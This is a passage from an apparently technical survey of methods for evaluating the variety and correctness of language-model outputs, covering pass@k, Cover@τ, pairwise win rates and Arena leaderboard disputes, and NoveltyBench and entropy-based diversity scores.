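On 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a smaller base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. But a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat its base model throughout the pass@k curve, so pass@k doesn't automatically favour base models.

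Their detailed results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Of the six training algorithms they compared on the 821 problems, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, with scores of 69.2% to 69.7%. On another test, MATH500, all six exceeded the base model's score. Most of these differences were around one percentage point and may be noise, but they don't support the claim that base models always score higher at large k.

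### Lost ability or lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the unit tests by luck is very unlikely. However, the sets of problems they checked by hand were small.

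Wen, Liu and colleagues checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both its final answer and its written chain of thought are correct. A language model checked each chain several times. A 32-billion-parameter base model again caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model led on CoT-Pass@K for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

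The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. A judge that sometimes approves flawed reasoning would help whichever model produces more flawed solutions, so such mistakes probably don't explain the trained model's lead. But a judge that rejects sound reasoning because it is untidy could penalize the base model unfairly. Training made little difference on two easier tests and gave no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and less restricted answers.

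Guessing can raise pass@k substantially when few answers are possible. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem with 8,192 attempts at each, but random guessing among the 30 values would solve 99% of them with 128 attempts. A base model's lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence of ability, while its lead on programming problems is harder to dismiss as guessing.

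Later studies show that training can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but doesn't have to. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained in the usual ways still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Both pass@1 and pass@k were better than with standard training when the model was also penalized for dropping solutions that the original model gave.

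Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. Training rarely rewards solutions to these problems because they seldom appear among the sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Keeping the model close to its base version on problems with no success in eight attempts improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, instead reward each sample for what it adds to the group's coverage of correct solutions.

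The size of the effect varies between tests. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SPS* that more training did not steadily raise pass@128 on AIME 2025. Their method scored 63.3% on another competition, ten percentage points more than GRPO, a difference of only three problems out of 30. In *INFUSER*, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128 on four mathematics tests, but the curves crossed at k = 4 on a test of general reasoning.

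Whether a problem counts as solvable therefore depends on k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@k with k no larger than 8 to measure whether training has expanded a model's reasoning. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, pass@8 rises from 0.08 to 0.996, which looks like a new ability. But the base model would already score 0.92 at k = 256, so most of the gain is in reliability. Evaluators need results at both small and large k to distinguish new abilities from improved reliability.

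### Requiring a minimum share of correct samples

Cover@τ, a proposed replacement for pass@k, requires a model to solve a problem reliably, not just once. Dragoi and colleagues define it as the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Suppose model 1 solves every problem half the time, and model 2 always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Model 1 has a Cover@0.2 of 1 and a Cover@0.8 of 0, while model 2 scores 0.5 on both. Pass@10 is 0.999 for model 1 and 0.5 for model 2, so someone looking only at pass@10 would not see that model 1 is unreliable.

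The two measures are closely related. If G(τ) is the value of Cover@τ, then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

A problem with success rate p counts towards G(τ) at every threshold up to p, and integrating the weight from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 128, more than 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.02, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

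Dragoi and colleagues found that two training algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, had nearly the same pass@1 averaged over five mathematical tasks (17.9% and 18.0%). GRPO had a higher Cover@0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%), but GSPO had a higher Cover@0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%). The base model had a Cover@0.2 of 14.9% and a Cover@0.8 of 1.1%. These differences matter to someone who will use the first answer. But a user who has a good checker and can easily make many attempts can benefit from a 1% success rate on a problem, which Cover@0.2 counts as a failure.

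Thresholds also make the estimate sensitive to small samples. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.25, its observed rate over eight samples will reach a threshold of 0.2 only 63% of the time.

Cover@τ doesn't detect collapse either. If any valid answer counts as correct, Collapsed, Matched and Even pass every threshold. If only the hidden reference counts, the score becomes the chance that the model gives the reference a probability of at least τ. At τ = 0.25, Even scores 1 and Matched scores 0.7. At τ = 0.5, Collapsed scores 0.4 and Matched scores 0, because Matched gives no single answer at least half the time. The best distribution at that threshold gives A and B half the time each and scores 0.7.

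### Bayesian estimates of the success rate

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness, the instability of rankings based on few samples. They first assume that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each problem. After c successes in n samples, their estimate of the rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). In the earlier case of two successes in ten, it is 3/12 = 0.25, with a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0.06 and 0.52. Averaging over problems gives the model's score and a measure of that score's uncertainty. They recommend not declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

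In tests of 11 models on competition mathematics, a proposed alternative to pass@k produced a stable ranking after about 44 samples per problem on one test and 27 on another. Rankings based on pass@k took about 70 and 49. But the reference ranking was the alternative method's own estimate after 80 samples. With the starting assumption used in these tests, that method provably ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1. The comparison therefore shows how quickly each method reproduces a pass@1 ranking, and pass@k with a larger k measures something else.

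For the same reason, the Bayesian estimate can't replace a measure of variety. After ten samples of the example prompt, Collapsed, Matched and Even would all have an estimate of 11/12, or 0.92. The method also allows more than two categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, each with its own weight. But the score is linear in the model's probabilities, so, like single-reference matching, it can't penalize a model for always giving the same top-rated answer.

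## Pairwise preference win rates

Pass@k needs a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and no such checker exists for tasks like writing bedtime stories. But most readers can say which of two stories they prefer. An evaluator can therefore show a judge one answer from each of two models, ask which one they prefer, and repeat this over many prompts. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

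### From votes to ratings

The judge can be a person or a language model. The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

Model judges are cheaper than human ones. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a judge model compares one response from each method on each prompt. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A method wins only if both verdicts favour it, and a disagreement counts as a tie. Some evaluators count a tie as half a win for each side, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties.

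A plain average of wins would be unfair if some models faced weaker opponents than others. Leaderboards therefore usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor i a rating rᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

The software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 only sets the scale, which comes from the Elo ratings used in chess. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. The formula implies that odds multiply. If model 1 beats model 2 60% of the time, and model 2 beats model 3 60% of the time, then model 1 should beat model 3 69% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly.

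### The case for win rates

Win rates need no reference answers and no measure of distance between texts. A judge reads each answer in full and can weigh a factual error against a dull plot.

Direct comparison can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer was better by the study's reference standard. Comparing those answers side by side produced a verdict 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Judges can also detect poor text that scores well on an automatic metric. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tested simple generators whose predictable text does well on perplexity. Three of four model judges ranked all of these generators below every trained model.

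The strongest theoretical argument comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and the prevalences in preference data. Their proof considers any score that depends on the model, the prompts, the judge's preferences and the answers of a competitor. It imposes two conditions:

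1. If there is one prompt and each side always gives the same answer, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer.
2. If a model is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

Any distribution is a mixture of single answers. The second condition therefore turns the score into an average over single comparisons, and the first fixes the value of each comparison. What remains is

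score = average of h(probability that the judge prefers y to y₀)

over the prompts, the model's answers y and the competitor's answers y₀. Here h can be any increasing function, and h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate.

The choice of h can reverse a ranking. Suppose each of model 1's answers beats the competitor 60% of the time, while half of model 2's answers beat it 95% of the time and the other half 20%. Model 1 has the higher ordinary win rate, at 60% compared with 57.5%. But if h is the logarithm of the odds, model 2 has the higher average score, at 0.78 compared with 0.41.

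The theorem takes the judge, the prompts and the competitor as given, so it can't show that the judge's preferences are sound. It also covers only data in which a judge compares one answer with another, which excludes human reference answers and judgments of whole sets of answers.

The second condition is questionable when variety matters. On the example prompt, a model that always answers A has a Brier score of −0.20, and one that always answers B has −0.40. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.20, better than both, but the condition would place it midway between them. Anyone who thinks a mixture can be better than every model in it has to reject the condition, and the theorem then no longer applies. A score that meets the condition is linear in the model's probabilities, as single-reference matching is, so it can't be strictly proper.

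### A slight preference rewards collapse

Suppose judges prefer A to each of the other valid answers 55% of the time, have no preference among B, C and D, and always reject the invalid answer X. When Collapsed meets Matched, both give A in 40% of comparisons, and each gets half a win. In the other 60%, Collapsed's A wins 55% of the time. Its win rate is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.53

| | Win rate against Matched | Brier score |
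|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 53.0% | −0.20 |
| Matched | 50.0% | 0.30 |
| Even | 49.3% | 0.25 |
| Careless | 39.4% | 0.20 |

The win rate ranks the four models in the same order as single-reference matching. If the evaluator discards ties, Collapsed's lead grows to 55%. A weaker preference for A would shrink the lead but not remove it. With no preference among valid answers, Collapsed, Matched and Even would tie.

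Repetition does not lower Collapsed's win rate, because each comparison contains only one of its answers. The judge sees only one copy of A, as each user does, and so cannot tell how often Collapsed repeats it.

The preference for A may not reflect a real difference in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to score answers separately and also to compare them. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores significantly favoured either side. Both judges still picked winners, and their verdicts often flipped on questions where the scores were almost equal. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* also pushes its judge to pick a winner, by allowing a tie only if the two responses are identical in value. Random verdicts cancel out over many comparisons, but if a judge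 slightly favours a certain name or opening line, a model can win more often by using it every time. A model that gives the same response to every prompt has even scored high with automatic judges.

### How preference training exaggerates majorities

Developers also use pairwise preferences to train models. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the standard method turns a modest majority preference into near-unanimity in the model's outputs.

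Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices, which gives each answer y a reward r(y). It then trains the language model to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. A larger regularisation weight β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The distribution that maximises this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

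Suppose a share p of raters prefer the first of two answers. The fitted rewards then differ by ln[p/(1 − p)], so

new odds = starting odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the weight β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. At β = 1, it would do so 60% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51% preference leads the model to give the majority's answer 98% of the time.

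Applying the 55% preference for A to Matched with β = 0.1 raises A's share from 40% to 83%. The model's win rate against its original version rises from 50% to 52%, while its Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.04.

These figures describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, this kind of training raised win rates much less than the theory predicted. Exaggeration can also be useful. If 60% of raters choose the better answer and the rest make a mistake, a model should give the better answer every time. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement was probably noise. Their method adds a separate weight for variety that can, in theory, make the model's shares match the raters'. In practice, their models did best when they moved only partway toward that match, because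 quality fell when variety rose too far.

A vote share alone isn't enough to determine how much to sharpen a model's output distribution, because a 60% share can mean either that 60% of people firmly prefer one answer or that everyone is nearly indifferent.

### Private tests and published ratings

A rating can also mislead because a developer chose which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under code names and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4.

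The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, for the same reason as in best-of-k. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. The simulated gain depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain in points is proportional to the standard deviation.

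LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. Noise alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high. LMArena also pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants.

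New votes remove only the gain that comes from luck. If the variants really differ, the published one is the one voters like best, and its lead lasts. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But 27 attempts also give a developer more chances to fit voters' tastes in tone and layout. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

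Developers who test more variants also collect more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the rankings and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models in them.

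Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every tested variant's score and to limit private tests, for example to three variants at a time. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. If they release one of them, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but developers can still select the variant that best suits voters' tastes.

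### Length, style and repeated prompts

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the leaderboard corrected for this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds of winning = difference in strength + c₁ × difference in length + c₂ × difference in formatting

The software estimates the weights c₁ and c₂ from the votes, and the strengths then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. This correction changed the ranking. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the correction in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects for how long a reply takes to load.

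Such corrections rely on votes from ordinary use, not experiments, so if better models also tend to write longer answers, the correction may remove credit they deserve. Arena acknowledges this problem for tone, since cheerful answers may also be better. A developer can still benefit from any feature missing from the formula. The correction also doesn't help with collapse, because it adjusts single comparisons and doesn't involve comparing two answers from the same model.

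Factual errors are too serious to treat as matters of style, but *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each quality separately made model judges better at assessing facts but did not significantly improve crowd workers' assessments.

The choice of prompts matters too, because a rating is an average over them. If 60% of prompts test coding and 40% test writing, a given improvement in coding raises the rating 1.5 times as much as the same improvement in writing, so developers have a reason to neglect writing. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who repeatedly release whichever new model gets the highest Elo rating. Over 32 runs, the models became more specialised, improving most at skills that the initial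 prompts happened to over-represent. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made them specialise even more.

Liu and colleagues propose computing ratings from a game in which one player picks prompts and two others pick models. Copying a prompt doesn't change the ratings at the equilibrium the researchers select. Arena has used a simpler remedy since July 2025, keeping only a limited number of votes on the most frequent prompts. This removed about 10% of all votes when it took effect, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's method counts identical prompts, so a reworded copy could probably avoid the limit.

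### Preferences that go in circles

Bradley-Terry ratings assume that if judges favour A over B and B over C, they will also favour A over C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, which compares every model with one fixed baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

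When Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts, cycles in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A largely disappeared, but the ranking still depended on the baseline model. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting Bradley-Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The study used older judge models, and current ones may be more consistent, but similar models remain the hardest to rank.

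When preferences are pooled across people, a cycle can come from differing tastes rather than mistakes. Suppose a third of users rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that always outputs A loses to one that always outputs C. Only a model that outputs each story a third of the time can't lose on average to any competitor. Win rates can therefore reward variety if the competitor can adapt to the model, but how much variety they reward depends on the preference cycle rather than the target distribution. Against a fixed competitor, some single answer always does at least as well as any mixture.

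### If each user sees only one answer

A defender of win rates can accept all this and still deny that collapse is a fault. If most people prefer A and each person asks only once, giving everyone A pleases more people than giving them any mixture of answers. On this view, an evaluator who penalises Collapsed favours giving some users a less popular answer for the sake of a statistic that none of them will see.

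The argument is sound for a single request but weakens when people ask again. Suppose 55% of users prefer A and 45% prefer B. On the first request, a model that chooses evenly between the two gives 50% of users their favourite, while Collapsed, which always gives A, does so for 55%. After two requests, the first model has given 75% of users their favourite at least once, while Collapsed is still at 55%.

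When tastes differ, Collapsed gives the 45% who prefer B the wrong answer every time. A model that knew each user's taste could avoid this without randomness. However, a win rate averaged over all users doesn't show whether a model serves the same minority badly on every prompt. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people favour raising the minimum wage and the rest are split among three other policies. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time would leave out the views of almost half the population.

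Some harms appear only across many users, such as when a model suggests the same name to many shops. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that words typical of ChatGPT have become orders of magnitude more common in academic papers. Each writer may have chosen the better sentence, but the papers now sound more alike. The harm from this is hard to measure, and pairwise comparisons could not reveal it, however many were collected.

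### Comparing sets of answers

The natural remedy is to show the judge several answers from each model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* that people may have no preference between two single answers but a clear one between two groups of answers. If a model is asked for a random digit, 3 and 5 are equally good answers, but ten replies of 3 are worse than a mixture. A picture of a software engineer can show a man or a woman, but a set showing only men suggests a stereotype.

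Evaluators already use such comparisons in several forms. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), people rate single responses for quality, then compare two groups of three for variety, judging ideas and formatting separately. If one group is too poor to judge, they choose the other. *RISE-RL* (2026) uses a model judge to compare sets of six stories, with instructions to ignore similarities that the prompt requires.

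A judge who looks only for variety may reward bad answers. *T-DIG* (2026) therefore reports two win rates for sets of four images. The first is how often raters find the method's set more varied. The second counts only the wins in which that set also matches the prompt at least as well as the other set. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), a model judge scores the quality of each of eight texts and groups the valid ones by topic and structure. A program then computes separate scores for quality and variety, and an invalid text cannot raise the variety score.

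These methods would catch Collapsed, but they always score more variety as better. Suppose a judge sees four answers from each model and prefers the set with more different valid answers, treating equal numbers as a tie. Matched then beats Collapsed 98% of the time, but it loses to Even 57% of the time because the judge can't know that D should be rare.

An evaluator could give the judge a third set, written by people, and ask which model's set resembles it more. With large sets, the model closer to the human distribution would nearly always win. With small sets, counting wins can favour a model that has collapsed onto one answer, even if the judge uses a strictly proper score. Suppose people answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the evaluator scores each model against one human answer using the Brier score, where higher is better. When the human answer is A, a model that always says A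 scores 1, while a perfect model scores 0.68. The collapsed model therefore wins on 60% of prompts, although its average score is 0.20 and the perfect model's is 0.52. Evaluators who have a proper score should average it rather than count wins.

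## Counts of distinct and valid answers

The simplest way to measure the variety of a model's answers is to sample several and count the different ones. NoveltyBench does this with 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. GPT-4o picked the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Its choices agreed with a human's on 85 of 100 prompts that the researchers checked.

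### How NoveltyBench scores a model

Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names is therefore not a new answer. A trained classifier applies this rule to a model's answers one at a time, comparing each with a random member of every class found so far. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The first score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers.

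The second score, utility, adds quality and the user's patience. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p = 0.8 and otherwise stops, so later answers count for less:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^k)] × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ, summed over the k answers

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if the answer belongs to the same class as an earlier one. Quality is scored by a reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings. For three answers rated 8, 7 and 6, the utility is 7.15 if all three differ and 4.85 if the second repeats the first.

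In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues drew ten independent answers per prompt from each of 20 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models gave the most varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest count of distinct answers among all 20 models, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because many of its answers were poor.

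Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published replies. Telling three of the models to be original barely increased the variety of their answers. Asking them for a different answer each time, in the same chat, made their answers about as varied as the people's, but those answers are no longer independent.

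The leaderboard on the NoveltyBench website lists each of these counts exactly one higher than the latest version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues. A December 2025 run of GPT-4o mini on the UK government's re-implementation of the benchmark supports the lower figures. It found 2.62 distinct answers, close to the paper's 2.65. Its utility was 3.55 instead of 3.11 because it used a different reward model. That difference is larger than the gap in utility between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so utilities from different reward models are not comparable.

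### Newer models and the effect of accuracy

A count of distinct correct answers rises with accuracy as well as variety, so it can mislead about variety on tasks where models often fail. Suppose one model is right only 20% of the time but spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions. In eight samples, it finds an average of 1.35 distinct solutions. A second model is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10% of the time. It finds an average of 1.57 in eight samples, so it scores higher even though its correct answers are much less varied.

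d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, instead measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. This is 0.75 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. Their benchmark, ModeBench, uses problems such as colouring a graph or writing a Python function, for which a program can check an answer and also identify which solution it is. Rewording an answer therefore can't make it count as new.

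They tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three easiest of the five levels, these models were right 99.1% of the time, but two correct answers differed only 23% of the time on average. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters gave correct answers that differed 57% of the time, but it solved only 27% of the problems.

Drawing more samples yielded few additional solutions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered each problem 512 times. On the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average, it found between one and four. Collapse on these tasks is therefore at least as severe as NoveltyBench found in older models, though it does not harm a programmer who needs only one working function.

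### Diversity as the exponential of entropy

Banayeeanzade and colleagues separate variety from correctness by reporting two numbers. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to valid answers. To compute diversity, the evaluator removes the invalid answers, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates

diversity = exp(H) / (number of valid answers), where H = −Σ p ln p

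H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities p, and exp(H) is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. For Matched, H is 1.28 and exp(H) is 3.60, so its diversity is 3.60/4 = 0.90. For Collapsed, diversity is 1/4 = 0.25.

The formula requires a list of all valid answers and their probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from a few samples doesn't work well when the list is long. Ten samples can contain at most ten different answers, so even a perfect model couldn't score above 0.2 when asked to name a random US state. No such list exists for stories, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues had to measure variety in other ways.

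### Why sampling misses valid answers

In experiments on 14 models, they examine the probabilities of individual tokens to find the cause of low diversity. One fault, which they call order miscalibration, is that some invalid tokens are more likely than valid ones. This matters because common sampling rules discard less likely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely, top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p, and min-p drops any token whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's.

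To see which tokens are valid, the researchers forced a model to use each candidate in turn, let it finish the text and had a judge model rate the result. In a story that began with "In", the candidate ranked 201st produced "In Obsidian City" and a good story. The 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", but "Darth", ranked about 35,000th, also led to a good story, so any rank cutoff that keeps both good stories also keeps the misspelling.

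The losses from a cutoff multiply over a long text. If a cutoff discards a fifth of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the valid texts remain possible. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then compared the usual sampling rules with an oracle filter, which uses the judge's labels to keep only valid tokens for the first two steps. For each other rule, they searched over temperatures and cutoffs and reported the most varied result with a validity of at least 0.8.

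| Sampling rule | Average embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Word overlap between answers (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle's advantage suggests that the models can produce valid alternatives that the usual rules miss. But its margin over top-k is small compared with the reported variation of 0.14 to 0.15 around each average distance. The oracle also appears to choose evenly among the valid tokens it keeps, so some of its gain may come from flattening the probabilities rather than better filtering. The judge's labels agree with people's only about 81% of the time.

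The other fault, shape miscalibration, is that valid tokens have the wrong probabilities even when they rank above the invalid ones. If all states should be equally likely, "New" should be four times as likely as "Texas", because four state names begin with it. In practice, a few tokens get most of the probability and the rest is spread over a long tail of valid and invalid tokens, so raising the temperature increases diversity but lowers validity.

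A second oracle helps distinguish bad cutoffs from bad ranking. At each step it is given the number of valid tokens, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama 3.1 8B named US states, this oracle achieved full validity and diversity, so the valid tokens already ranked first and the ordinary rules were cutting in the wrong place. When models had to give random numbers with a limit on their sum, the oracle still fell short, which points to bad ranking as well.

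Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit for an idealised model in which valid tokens always rank first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the highest possible diversity is at least halved for each position where more than one token is valid, so with ten such positions it is at most about 0.1%. Real token probabilities don't follow this pattern exactly, but the proof shows why changing the temperature alone works poorly for long answers.

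### Diversity coverage

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, combine variety and quality without assuming that users lose patience. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality ratings of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total, which is 500 for 50 answers rated up to 10. They used the NoveltyBench classifier and reward model, but asked each model to list every answer it could, repeating the request until they had 50 answers.

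| Model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1 | 3.9 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave better answers than the much older GPT-4o mini, but not more varied ones. These results are for answers generated as lists rather than independently. Answers got worse later in the lists, and models gave better answers when asked for only one.

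Among 18 open models, none was best for most prompts. On 30% of the NoveltyBench prompts taken from real conversations, the best model led the second-best by less than 5%. Choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight would raise coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%, though part of that gain is luck, as with any best-of-k score. A small program trained to choose a model from the prompt reached 26.3%. On questions with a short list of correct answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best single model already covered 96.9%.

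### Raising the score without better answers

The next table shows these measures for the example prompt, with ten independent samples for the first two. We assume a quality of 10 for valid answers and 1 for the invalid answer X.

| | Distinct answers | Utility | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Matched | 3.51 | 5.25 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Even | 3.77 | 5.57 | 1 | 1 |
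| Careless | 4.46 | 5.04 | 0.8 | 1 |

All the measures of variety detect Collapsed, but none ranks Matched first. Careless has the highest plain count because X adds a class. Leaving out X lowers its count to 3.57, still above Matched's, because Careless gives D twice as often as Matched does. Diversity coverage barely separates the last three models, since 50 samples from any of them would almost certainly include all four valid answers.

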